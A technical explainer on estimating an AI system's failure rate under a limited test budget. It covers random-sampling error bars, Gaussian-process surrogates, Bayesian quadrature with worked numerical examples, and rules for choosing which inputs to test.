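# Estimating an AI system's failure rate with a fixed test budget: Bayesian quadrature and the choice of test inputs

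## Failure rates, limited tests and surrogate models

Testers measure how reliable an AI system is by running it on a set of inputs and recording how badly it does on each one. Each run takes time and money, so testers have to choose which inputs to use. Bayesian quadrature is a statistical method for making this choice when the goal is to estimate an average, such as the share of requests on which a system fails. The tester fits a model to the results so far, uses it to predict results on untested inputs, and averages the predictions. The method also estimates how uncertain that average is. Other methods choose inputs where failure seems likely.

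Suppose a tester can run only 200 tests on a new customer-support assistant. Her employer wants to know how often the assistant will fail once customers use it, and also the worst failures it can produce. A set of 200 inputs that answers one question may be of little use for the other. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) draws the same distinction between stress tests, which put a model in situations that almost never come up in real traffic, and attempts to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release.

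### Scores, rates and regions

Let x stand for one input, for instance a customer's message. The *failure score* f(x) measures how badly the system fails on x. Often it takes only two values, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, but a tester can also grade failures in between. The *test distribution* p(x) gives the probability with which she assumes each input will occur in use. The *failure rate* S is the average of the failure score under that distribution:

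S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a testing method from Google DeepMind, set up the evaluation of generative models in these terms. Nobody can list every message a customer might send, so they replace the integral with an average over a *test pool*, a finite list of M inputs that they treat as a random sample from p:

S ≈ (1/M) × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_M)]

The *failure region* is the set of inputs whose score reaches a threshold λ that the tester chooses. The worst failure is the input with the highest score. Invented figures for the support assistant show how much these quantities can differ.

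| Kind of message | Share of traffic, p | Failure score, f |
|---|---|---|
| Question about opening hours | 90% | 0 |
| Question about refund rules | 8% | 0.2 |
| Dispute over a bill in two currencies | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| Stranger asking for access to an account | 0.1% | 1 |

With λ at 0.5, the failure region holds the last two rows, which make up 2.0% of traffic. The failure rate S is 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.019 × 0.6 + 0.001 × 1, or 2.84%. The two figures differ because S counts every failure in proportion to its severity, including the mild ones below the threshold. If the tester scored everything in the failure region 1 and everything else 0, S would also be 2.0%. The worst failure contributes only 0.1 of the 2.84 points, so her estimate of S could be very accurate even if she never discovered that the assistant lets strangers into accounts. A random sample of 200 messages from this traffic has an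 18% chance of including that failure.

A language model can also answer the same message well on one run and badly on the next. In that case, f(x) is the average score over the model's possible answers, and a single run gives only a noisy estimate of it.

### Three tasks

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars divide the work more finely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three tasks for a system that the tester can run but cannot analyse from the inside. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses the same three tasks.

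*Falsification* means finding any input in the failure region, such as either of the last two rows in the example. It helps uncover unknown failure modes. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failing input with the highest probability p(x), which here is the two-currency bill. *Failure probability estimation* means estimating the probability of failure under the test distribution, which here is 2.0%. An authority needs this kind of estimate before it certifies a system.

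Most-likely failure analysis ranks failures by how often they occur, so it does not identify the worst one. To answer the employer's question about the worst failure, a tester has to rank failures by severity. This requires a graded score, because every failure ties for worst under a 0/1 score.

Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, since their method collects many failures along the way. Their main case was a neural network that finds runways in camera images. They varied the aircraft's glide angle and its distance from the runway in a flight simulator and let their algorithm choose 999 tests. The network missed the runway in 571 of them, a *hit rate* (the share of chosen tests that turn out to be failures) of 57%. Their estimate of the failure probability was about a hundred times lower, at 0.58%, because the algorithm concentrated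 its tests where failures were. If that estimate is right, random sampling would have found about six failures. Nobody knew the network's true failure probability, so the 0.58% has no independent check.

### Random sampling as the baseline

The simplest way to estimate S is to draw n inputs at random from the test distribution, run them, and report the share that fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the error of this procedure for language models by treating the test questions as random draws from a much larger population that nobody sees. With a 0/1 score, the result of one test has variance S(1 − S). Averaging n independent tests divides that variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

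standard error = √( S(1 − S) / n )

The tester does not know S, so she uses the observed share instead. Her estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is then a 95% interval, meaning that if she repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate.

If the true failure rate is 5%, an estimate from 200 tests has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points. A tester should expect around ten failures and a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 8%. That is precise enough for many decisions, but halving the error takes four times as many tests. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point either way would take about 1,825 tests.

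If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that all 200 of her tests pass is 0.9999^200, or about 98%. An observed failure rate of zero gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero and misses the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) describe this collapse in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and take it as a sign that the assumptions behind the usual interval may not suit small tests.

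It is better to ask which failure rates would make 200 straight passes implausible. A system with failure rate s passes all 200 tests with probability (1 − s)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when s is 1.49%. Medical statisticians use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n for n tests, here 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about the harms of treatments, gives the rule but warns that observing zero events does not show a treatment to be harmless. After 200 passes, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. The true rate in this case is 150 times smaller, but she cannot distinguish between the two rates with only 200 tests.

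The standard interval is also unreliable when there are only a few failures. With one to three failures in 200 tests, its lower end falls below zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a classical correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that assumes beforehand that all rates are equally plausible. For zero failures in 200 tests, the upper limits are 1.9% and 1.8% respectively. Both are slightly above the rule of three's limit because these intervals also allot part of the 5% error to the lower end.

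The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Two hundred questions about twenty documents can therefore provide much less information than two hundred questions each about a different document.

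Repeating the same input is also usually a poor use of a fixed budget. In one of Miller's worked examples, where questions range evenly from easy to hard, running every question twice cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, while using those extra runs on new questions would cut it by half.

Random sampling can detect low failure rates if the sample is big enough. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 public conversations, had several OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and used another model to grade the replies. By the rule of three, a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. Much lower rates need other methods. OpenAI warns that even a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

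### What a test costs

Samples of that size are practical only when the system runs quickly and grading is automatic. Huang and colleagues point out that older machine learning systems answered almost instantly, and testers compared each answer with a stored label. A generative model may take seconds or much longer to respond, and then a person or another model has to judge the response.

Testing agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under $2 each. Doing each run eight times to measure consistency would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate machine-learning research from scratch, costs far more per run, at about $400 per attempt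 plus $66 for a model to grade it. Two hundred such tests would cost about $93,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) suggests that the makers of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, settled for one run per model partly because a run can cost thousands of dollars.

Human scoring is slow even when the test runs are cheap. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a rough internal estimate of six to eight minutes for a trained rater to score a five-minute voice session. If three raters each scored all 100 sessions in a weekly batch, they would need about 35 hours in total, so the tester's 200 would take about 70. Model judges scored the same batch for a few dollars. In specialised fields, the reference answers can be the main expense. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce.

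### Replacing tests with predictions

Random sampling requires almost no assumptions about f. In their survey *Bayesian Quadrature*, Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) connect the method's slow progress to this. A tester who assumes that similar inputs get similar scores can learn about many inputs from a single test, but the test will mislead her about those inputs if the assumption is wrong.

A *surrogate* is a statistical model that uses such an assumption to predict the failure scores of inputs the tester has not yet run, and it takes little compute. The usual surrogate in this field is a *Gaussian process*, which gives every input a predicted score and an uncertainty. Its *kernel* is the function that sets how strongly the scores of any two inputs vary together.

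In a simplified example, a system summarises documents, and only a document's length affects its failure score. The tester plots length, from 1 to 100 pages, on the horizontal axis and failure score on the vertical axis. She guesses a score of 0.1 at every length, so she draws a flat line at 0.1, with a grey band of even width around it to show her uncertainty. This is the *prior*, what the surrogate assumes before any tests. She then chooses a kernel in which the correlation between scores fades with distance, as Moss and colleagues do. Her kernel gives documents that differ by 5 pages a correlation of 0.78 and documents that differ by 60 pages a correlation of 0.05.

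She runs a 20-page document and the summary is fine. The line drops to 0 at 20 pages, and the band there shrinks to zero width. At 25 pages the line is now at 0.02 and the band is 63% of its original width. At 80 pages almost nothing has changed. Then she runs an 80-page document, and the system fails completely. The line rises to 1 there and slopes down on either side. At 50 pages, far from both tests, the line is at 0.27 and the band still has 95% of its original width. The updated line and band are the *posterior*, the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty after the tests. Bayesian quadrature averages the height of the line, giving more weight to the lengths that customers send most often, and calculates the uncertainty of that average from the band and the correlations.

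Real prompts differ in many ways, so the evaluator has to decide what makes two of them similar. Huang and colleagues describe prompts using either *score features*, which record how earlier models scored on each prompt, or *prompt features*, which are embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt's text. The choice matters because if the summariser in the example fails because of tables rather than length, the kernel spreads each test result to the wrong prompts.

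An *acquisition function* is a rule that chooses the next test by scoring every untested input by how useful it would be to run. If most customers send documents of about 50 pages, a rule for estimating the failure rate will test that length, because it counts for a lot in the average and the surrogate's predictions there are uncertain. *Integral variance reduction*, a rule of this type, picks the input expected to reduce the uncertainty about the average the most. A rule for finding failures might test 85 pages, where the line is at 0.80, even if hardly any customer sends a document that long.

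## From test results to a distribution over the failure rate

In the summariser example, the line and band showed a Gaussian process before and after two tests. The formulas below extend that update to inputs of any kind, then average the result over the test pool to get a probability distribution for the failure rate S. The tester uses the centre of this distribution as her estimate and its spread as her uncertainty.

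### Updating the surrogate

Before any tests, the Gaussian process has two parts. The prior mean μ(x) is the score the tester expects on input x. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance she assumes between the scores of x and x′, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. She runs n inputs, which X stands for collectively, and records the results as a list y. The standard rules for Gaussian distributions, in the form that Huang and colleagues use, then give the posterior mean and covariance:

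μₙ(x) = μ(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

kₙ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x′)

Here k(x, X) is the row of n covariances between x and each tested input, K is the n-by-n matrix of covariances among the tested inputs, and y − μ(X) lists how far each result was from what she expected. Multiplying by K⁻¹, the inverse of K, accounts for overlap between tests, so two nearly identical inputs do not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

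When there is a single test and the prior variance is the same everywhere, an untested input that has correlation ρ with the tested one has its prediction moved by ρ times the difference between the tested input's result and its predicted value. Its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The prediction for the summariser's 25-page document therefore fell by 0.78 × 0.1, and its band narrowed to √(1 − 0.78²), or 63%, of its original width.

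If the system's answers vary from run to run, the tester adds a noise variance σ² to each diagonal entry of K. This makes every prediction depend less on any single result. Mahsereci and Karvonen know of only one substantial analysis of Bayesian quadrature with noisy results.

### Averaging over the pool

For a test pool of M inputs, the posterior mean and variance of the failure rate are

E[S | D] ≈ (1/M) × Σⱼ μₙ(xⱼ)

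V[S | D] ≈ (1/M²) × Σⱼ Σₗ kₙ(xⱼ, xₗ)

where D stands for the results so far. The estimate is the mean of the predictions for all M inputs, tested and untested. The variance adds up the posterior covariances of every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The pairs matter because predictions for similar inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out. The divisor is M² because each score counts for 1/M of the average and variance is in squared units.

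The estimate is also a weighted sum of the test results. Rearranging the first formula gives

E[S | D] ≈ μ̄ + w₁(y₁ − μ(x₁)) + … + wₙ(yₙ − μ(xₙ)), with w = K⁻¹k̄

where μ̄ is the average prior mean over the pool, and k̄ lists the average covariance of each tested input with the whole pool. A test gets a large weight if its input resembles many others in the pool, and it shares that weight with any similar input that the tester has also run. The weights depend only on the kernel, the noise variance and the choice of inputs, so she can calculate them before running a single test. Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Integration*, point out that weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

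### A pool of ten prompts

Suppose the pool has ten prompts in three groups: six in group A, three in B and one in C. The tester assumes that scores have a correlation of 0.9 within a group and zero between groups. She expects a score of 0.2 on every prompt, with a variance of 0.16, which is the variance of a 0/1 score that equals 1 a fifth of the time. The scores have no noise.

The covariance between two prompts in the same group is 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144. Group A has 6 variances and 30 covariances, one for each ordered pair of prompts, which add up to 6 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.144 = 5.28. Group B adds 1.344 and group C adds 0.16, for a total of 6.784. Dividing by 10² and taking the square root gives a prior standard deviation of 0.26.

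She runs one A prompt and it fails, scoring 0.8 more than she expected. The predictions for the other five A prompts rise by 0.9 × 0.8, to 0.92. Then she runs one B prompt and it passes, scoring 0.2 less than she expected, so the predictions for the other two B prompts fall by 0.18, to 0.02. Neither test changes the predictions for group C.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Group C | Estimate of S | Standard deviation |
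|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.2 each | 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| One A prompt fails | 1, then 0.92 for five | 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.139 |
| One B prompt passes | 1, then 0.92 for five | 0, then 0.02 for two | 0.2 | 0.584 | 0.083 |

After both tests, each untested A or B prompt has a variance of 0.16 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.0304 and a covariance of 0.0144 with each other untested prompt in its group. The variances and covariances sum to 0.44 for group A, 0.0896 for B and 0.16 for C, so the standard deviation is √0.6896 / 10, or 0.083. The single C prompt accounts for almost a quarter of the remaining variance. If the tester had added only the variances and left out the covariances, she would have reported a standard deviation of 0.061.

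The weights give the same estimate. The A test has a weight of (1 + 5 × 0.9)/10 = 0.55, and the B test has a weight of (1 + 2 × 0.9)/10 = 0.28. The remaining 0.17 is the weight on the prior mean of 0.2, so the estimate is 0.55 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.584. If she had drawn the same two prompts at random and taken the plain average, each result would have had a weight of 0.5, giving an estimate of 0.5.

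If she runs a second A prompt and it fails too, the plain average rises to 0.667. The Bayesian estimate rises only to 0.607, because she already expected that prompt to fail.

### How much rests on the assumed correlation

The tester has run two prompts out of ten and reports a standard deviation of 0.083. She can be this confident only because she assumed a correlation of 0.9. The same two results lead to quite different conclusions under other assumptions:

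| Assumed correlation within groups | Weight of A test | Weight of B test | Estimate of S | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.584 | 0.260 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.440 | 0.212 | 0.137 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.260 | 0.126 | 0.113 |

With zero correlation, each test gives information only about its own score, so the estimate stays close to the prior mean. The final standard deviation is still lower than with a correlation of 0.5, because the average of ten uncorrelated scores varies less even before any testing.

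Suppose she assumes a correlation of 0.9 when the true value is 0.5. Over many such pools, an estimate with weights of 0.55 and 0.28 has a root-mean-square error of 0.162, about twice what she reports. She cannot detect the mistake from her two results, because she tested only one prompt from each group and so never compared two that she assumed to be alike.

The posterior variance formula does not contain y, so if the A prompt had passed and the B prompt had failed, the estimate would have been 0.314, but the standard deviation would still have been 0.083. Briol and colleagues conclude that the stated uncertainty is valid only if the prior suits the function. Mahsereci and Karvonen therefore consider it essential to estimate the kernel from data. With a fixed kernel, another test can never increase the variance, but it can if the tester re-estimates the kernel and finds that f is rougher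 than she thought.

Estimating the kernel from very few tests can make the variance too small. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2002), in *Bayesian Monte Carlo*, integrated a smooth function of one variable and fitted the kernel to the same points they used for the estimate. In some of the smallest samples, the points happened to fit a function that varied much more slowly than the real one. The fitted correlations were then too high, which produced a poor estimate with a very small variance. The problem disappeared at about 16 points. Averaging over all plausible kernels would have reduced it, but that calculation has no exact formula. Huang and colleagues instead learn the kernel from earlier models' test results, which helps only if the new model fails in similar ways.

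A tester can reduce her dependence on the prior mean by treating it as an unknown constant, which makes the weights add up to one. In the ten-prompt pool, the weights become 0.635 and 0.365, so the estimate is 0.635. With zero correlation, the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain average, 0.5. Mahsereci and Karvonen recommend the unknown-constant version as a precaution for inputs with many dimensions, where a badly chosen kernel can make almost every pair of inputs look unrelated.

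A Gaussian process also allows impossible scores. If both prompts had passed, the estimate would have been 0.034, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.20. Rasmussen and Ghahramani occasionally got negative estimates of a quantity that cannot be negative. A model designed for 0/1 scores would avoid this, but the posterior of the average would no longer have an exact formula. Huang and colleagues tried one such model, using an approximation, and found that it often did worse. When they tested 1% of StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark, its average error was 16.5 percentage points, against 6.2 for random sampling. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, its error was 5.2 points, against 6.5 for random sampling. They consider the question open.

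### Where the method came from

"Quadrature" is an old word for calculating an area, and the method began as a way to approximate integrals. Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace the idea of a Gaussian prior on an unknown function to Henri Poincaré in 1896. In 1959 Al'bert Sul'din, a mathematician in Kazan, modeled a function as Brownian motion and worked out which weighted sum of its values estimates the integral with the smallest average squared error. He arrived at the trapezoidal rule, which joins the known points with straight lines and measures the area underneath. In 1972 Mike Larkin, a British numerical analyst, took the whole posterior distribution as the result.

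The statistician Persi Diaconis revived the subject in 1988 by asking which other classical rules have a Bayesian explanation of this kind. Sul'din and Larkin had linked Gaussian processes to such a rule long before, although *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) suggests that Diaconis may have been the first. Anthony O'Hagan's 1991 paper popularised the name "Bayesian quadrature", and Rasmussen and Ghahramani's paper followed in 2002. Oates and Sullivan think both papers partly rediscovered Larkin's work. The 2026 survey by Mahsereci and Karvonen is the first comprehensive account of the field.

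### Two kinds of uncertainty

O'Hagan's 1987 paper *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* raised two objections to ordinary random sampling, known as Monte Carlo, which Rasmussen and Ghahramani repeat. First, the estimate can depend on how the tester chose the inputs. Monte Carlo reweights the results to correct for the sampling distribution, so the same inputs and results would give different estimates if they had come from two different distributions. Second, Monte Carlo ignores where the inputs lie. If the third of three random points lands exactly on the second, it adds no information about a noiseless function, but the plain average counts that value twice.

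In their own experiment, the Bayesian estimate's error fell much faster than the plain average's beyond about ten points, because the function was smooth and the model could estimate its values between points.

However, ignoring the inputs has the advantage of not requiring any belief about which prompts resemble each other. The tester only has to draw her inputs at random. For two tests with one failure, the standard error, which describes variation over repeated random draws, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2), or 0.35, though this figure is crude for such a small sample. The 0.083 from Bayesian quadrature describes how much S could still vary among the score functions that fit both her prior and her results. Bayesian quadrature lets her choose the most informative inputs instead of drawing them at random, but it gives her no guarantee if her prior is wrong.

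### Integrals and computing cost

The original form of Bayesian quadrature averages over the test distribution, so the tester must integrate the kernel against p(x). Exact formulas exist for only a few combinations of kernel and distribution, mostly with uniform or Gaussian distributions, and Mahsereci and Karvonen call this a severe limitation. With a finite pool, these integrals become averages over the M inputs, so the tester doesn't need the formulas. For 200 tests and a pool of 1,000 prompts, calculating k̄ for the weights takes 200,000 kernel values, which a computer can calculate quickly.

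The finite-pool variance covers only the uncertainty about the pool's average, and the pool is itself a sample. If the true failure rate were 0.584, the average of a pool of ten random prompts would typically differ from it by √(0.584 × 0.416 / 10), or 0.16, even if the tester ran all ten. With 1,000 prompts, the typical difference would be 0.016.

Solving the equations that involve K is the other main computation. The work grows with the cube of the number of tests, so twice as many tests take about eight times as much computing. In 2002 Rasmussen and Ghahramani put the practical limit at a few thousand points. Huang and colleagues avoid the cubic growth when they describe each prompt by its scores from earlier models and use a linear kernel, which multiplies matching features and adds the products. With 15 earlier models, they only need to invert a 15-by-15 matrix, however many tests they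 run. Even without this shortcut, 200 tests require only around 200³, or eight million, basic operations, which take a laptop a fraction of a second.

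## Choosing the tests that most reduce uncertainty about the rate

The posterior variance of S does not depend on the scores, so the tester can calculate in advance how much each possible test would reduce that variance. Huang and colleagues estimate a failure rate using integral variance reduction, a rule that picks the input with the largest reduction.

### The gain from one test

Let V be the current posterior variance of S, and let v(x) be the posterior variance of the score on an untested input x. The posterior covariance between S and that score, c(x), is the average covariance between x and the M inputs in the pool:

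c(x) = (1/M) × Σⱼ kₙ(xⱼ, x)

If the tester runs x, the result will differ from the prediction by some amount, and she will move her estimate of S by b times that amount. With noise variance σ², the variance of her remaining error is

V − 2b c(x) + b² (v(x) + σ²)

This is smallest when b = c(x) / (v(x) + σ²), which is also the value in the Gaussian process update. Substituting it leaves a variance of V − c(x)² / (v(x) + σ²), so the test removes

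gain(x) = c(x)² / (v(x) + σ²)

The gain from testing x is large when x resembles many other inputs in the pool, because one result then corrects many predictions. Each test lowers c(x) for similar inputs, so later tests tend to use less similar inputs.

The test distribution affects the gain only through c(x). In a pool, common kinds of input appear more often and so add more terms to the sum. Over the full distribution, c(x) is the integral of kₙ(x′, x) p(x′) over x′. In *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature*, Huszár and Duvenaud (2012) describe a trade-off in which the variance falls as tests move towards inputs with high probability but rises as tests move closer together.

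In the support assistant example, the gain from a test depends strongly on p. Suppose messages of the same kind always get the same score, the scores of the four kinds are unrelated, and all have the same prior variance. The gain from testing a kind is then proportional to the square of its share of traffic. As a multiple of the prior variance, the gain is 0.9² = 0.81 for a question about opening hours and 0.001² = 0.000001 for a stranger's request for account access. The tester would therefore test the account request last, even though the assistant's worst failure occurs there.

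### The order of tests in the ten-prompt pool

The ten-prompt pool has six A prompts, three B prompts and one C prompt, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. In units of the prior variance of a single score, 0.16, S starts with a variance of 0.424. For a first test, c equals the weight calculated earlier, so the gain in the same units is 0.55² = 0.3025 for an A prompt, 0.28² = 0.0784 for a B prompt and 0.1² = 0.01 for the C prompt.

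| Test | Best gain in A | Best gain in B | Gain in C | Choice | Standard deviation of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3025 | 0.0784 | 0.0100 | A | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.0159 | 0.0784 | 0.0100 | B | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0041 | 0.0100 | A | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.0057 | 0.0041 | 0.0100 | C | 0.052 |

After one A test, each remaining A prompt has a variance of 0.19 and a covariance of 0.09 with each of the other four. Its c is (0.19 + 4 × 0.09)/10 = 0.055, and its gain is 0.055²/0.19, or 0.0159. This is a twentieth of the original gain but still more than the gain from the C prompt, because the five untested A predictions share an error. The C prompt therefore comes fourth, even though the earlier tests give no information about it.

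The predicted scores do not affect this order. If earlier models had often failed the C prompt, the tester might predict a score of 0.6 for it and 0.2 for every other prompt. A tester looking for the highest score would then run C first and remove 2.4% of the variance of S, while running an A prompt first would remove 71%.

An input outside the pool can also be useful. If the tester wrote an extra group A prompt, its gain would be 0.54², or 0.2916, because it would have a correlation of 0.9 with six of the ten prompts in the pool.

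When answers are noisy, repeating an old input can also reduce uncertainty, so the tester can compare it with trying a new one. Suppose the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance, and the tester has run one A prompt. Running it again has a gain of 0.027, while running a different A prompt has a gain of 0.039. This agrees with Miller's finding that new questions usually use the budget better than repeats. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies the same criterion to models whose answers vary, choosing each prompt by how much it is expected to reduce the variance of a benchmark-wide summary.

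### Uncertainty about one prompt

*Uncertainty sampling* is a simpler rule that picks the input with the largest posterior variance v(x). Mahsereci and Karvonen's version multiplies this variance by p(x)², which favours common inputs. If every prompt in the pool has the same weight, this factor doesn't change which input is picked. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, point out that uncertainty sampling reduces uncertainty about the function and not about its integral.

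In the ten-prompt pool, uncertainty sampling selects C by the third test at the latest, because C still has a variance of 1 when the remaining A and B prompts have 0.19. This does little harm in such a small pool, but a larger one can contain hundreds of outliers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the other 300 are uncorrelated with any other prompt. With 200 tests, uncertainty sampling selects one prompt from the large group and 199 outliers, which leaves S with a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points. Integral variance reduction selects all 200 prompts from the large group, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.87 points.

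Random selection does almost as well here. A typical random draw has 140 prompts from the large group and 60 outliers, and the same surrogate then gives a standard deviation of 0.91 points. With this many tests, most of the precision comes from the assumed correlation. Careful selection matters more when the tester can run only a few tests, as in the ten-prompt pool.

Rules for learning the surrogate's parameters can also waste tests on irrelevant inputs. In an experiment in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet learned* (2021), white noise made up about 20% of the inputs selected by BALD, a popular rule of this type, and the same share of those selected at random. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proposes a rule that instead reduces uncertainty about predictions on inputs drawn from a chosen target distribution.

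The best next test for predicting each prompt's result can differ from the best one for estimating the average. After one A test and one B test, running C would remove 1 unit from the total variance of the ten individual predictions, while a second A test would remove only 0.36. C is therefore the better choice for predicting individual results, but a second A test is better for estimating the average because it reduces an error that several predictions share.

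### The algorithm in ProEval

The tester has to recalculate the gain of every candidate after each test. Huang and colleagues make this fast with a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ(x) is a list of d features that describe the input. The surrogate's prediction is then the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the features, and all of its uncertainty about the scores comes from the d weights. Let Q be the posterior covariance matrix of these weights, which starts as the identity matrix, and let φ̄ be the average feature list over the pool. The algorithm repeats four steps:

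1. For every untested input, calculate gain(x) = (φ̄ᵀQφ(x))² / (σ² + φ(x)ᵀQφ(x)).
2. Run the input with the largest gain and record its score.
3. Replace Q with Q − Qφ(x)φ(x)ᵀQ / (σ² + φ(x)ᵀQφ(x)).
4. Update the estimate of S.

Step 3 uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the matrix in about d² operations, instead of the roughly d³ needed to invert it from scratch. With 15 features and 1,000 candidates, a full round takes a few hundred thousand multiplications.

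The choice of features determines which prompts the algorithm can select. A score feature is the difference between an earlier model's score on a prompt and the average score of all earlier models, multiplied by a constant. If every earlier model passed a prompt, all of that prompt's score features are zero. The surrogate then assigns zero uncertainty to the new model's score, so the gain from running the prompt is zero and the algorithm has no basis for selecting it, even if the new model would fail it.

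Each prompt's features sum to zero, so 15 earlier models provide only 14 independent directions. If the assumed noise is small, 14 well-chosen tests are enough to bring the stated uncertainty close to zero, however large the pool is.

### Greedy and planned selection

Picking the best single test each time is a *greedy* strategy, and it can be worse than planning several tests together. Mahsereci and Karvonen illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a score that varies like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The score at 0 is known to be 0, and the covariance between scores at x and x′ is the smaller of x and x′.

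For a single noiseless test, c(x) = x − x²/2 and v(x) = x, so the gain is x(1 − x/2)². This is largest at x = 2/3, where the test reduces the variance of the average from 1/3 to 1/27. The best second test is then at 1/3, which leaves a variance of 1/54, or 0.0185. A tester who plans both tests from the start puts them at 2/5 and 4/5 and ends with a variance of 1/75, or 0.0133. The greedy method's final variance is 39% higher. However, if she had to stop after the test at 4/5, her variance would be 0.045, compared with 0.037 for the greedy choice.

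In the ten-prompt pool, greedy selection finds the best set of tests for any budget because the groups are unrelated and each further test within a group reduces uncertainty less than the one before. In general, finding the best set is impractical, since there are more than 10²¹⁵ ways to choose 200 prompts from 1,000.

Greedy selection has only a very weak theoretical guarantee for reducing variance. When a quantity has strictly diminishing returns, greedy selection always achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Huszár and Duvenaud show that variance reduction has diminishing returns only approximately, so their guarantee subtracts an amount for every test. That amount can be as large as four times the highest correlation between two inputs. In the ten-prompt pool, this is up to 3.6 per test, while the total variance is only 0.424.

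Pronzato (2021), in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, proves that under greedy selection, an error measure equivalent to the posterior standard deviation of the average falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tests. If the assumed kernel is right, halving the error therefore takes twice as many tests instead of four times as many. Two numerical examples suggest that the proven bounds are too pessimistic.

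Jiang and colleagues propose a compromise that calculates a good set of tests for the remaining budget, runs only one of them, and then plans again. In their experiments it beat greedy baselines and was only slightly slower. Planning for the whole remaining budget was not always best, because the surrogate always has some error, which can spoil a long plan. If the kernel is fixed in advance, the tester can choose the whole set at the start, and replanning has no benefit.

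### Choosing a batch

A tester who runs many prompts in parallel has to choose them before she sees any results. Taking the prompts with the highest initial gains is a poor way to choose. In the ten-prompt pool, the three highest initial gains all belong to A prompts, and running three of them leaves a standard deviation of 0.126, compared with 0.066 for the greedy sequence A, B, A. Wagstaff, Hamid and Osborne (2018), in *Batch Selection for Parallelisation of Bayesian Quadrature*, warn that batches of the highest-ranked inputs contain near-duplicates.

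Two methods can choose a batch of inputs before any of them is tested. In the "Kriging Believer" method, the tester picks one input, updates the surrogate as if the result had matched its prediction, and then picks the next. She runs the real tests once the batch is full. The "local penalisation" method lowers the acquisition function around each input already in the batch, so that later choices tend to fall elsewhere. In experiments on artificial integrals, both methods reached accurate estimates in far fewer rounds as the batch size grew, and neither was clearly better.

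Wagstaff and colleagues used a surrogate whose variance depends on the results, so choosing inputs with pretended results could lead to different choices from testing one input at a time. With an ordinary Gaussian process and a fixed kernel, the choices are identical. Huang and colleagues note that testers can therefore calculate batches in advance and run them in parallel. This has a drawback only if the tester would otherwise have re-estimated the kernel between tests.

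### When some tests cost more than others

There are several ways to measure how much a test teaches the tester about S. She could use the variance it removes, the information it provides or the precision it leaves, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Gessner, Gonzalez and Mahsereci (2019), in *Active Multi-Information Source Bayesian Quadrature*, show that all three depend on a single number, the squared correlation between S and the test result:

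ρ²(x) = c(x)² / [V × (v(x) + σ²)]

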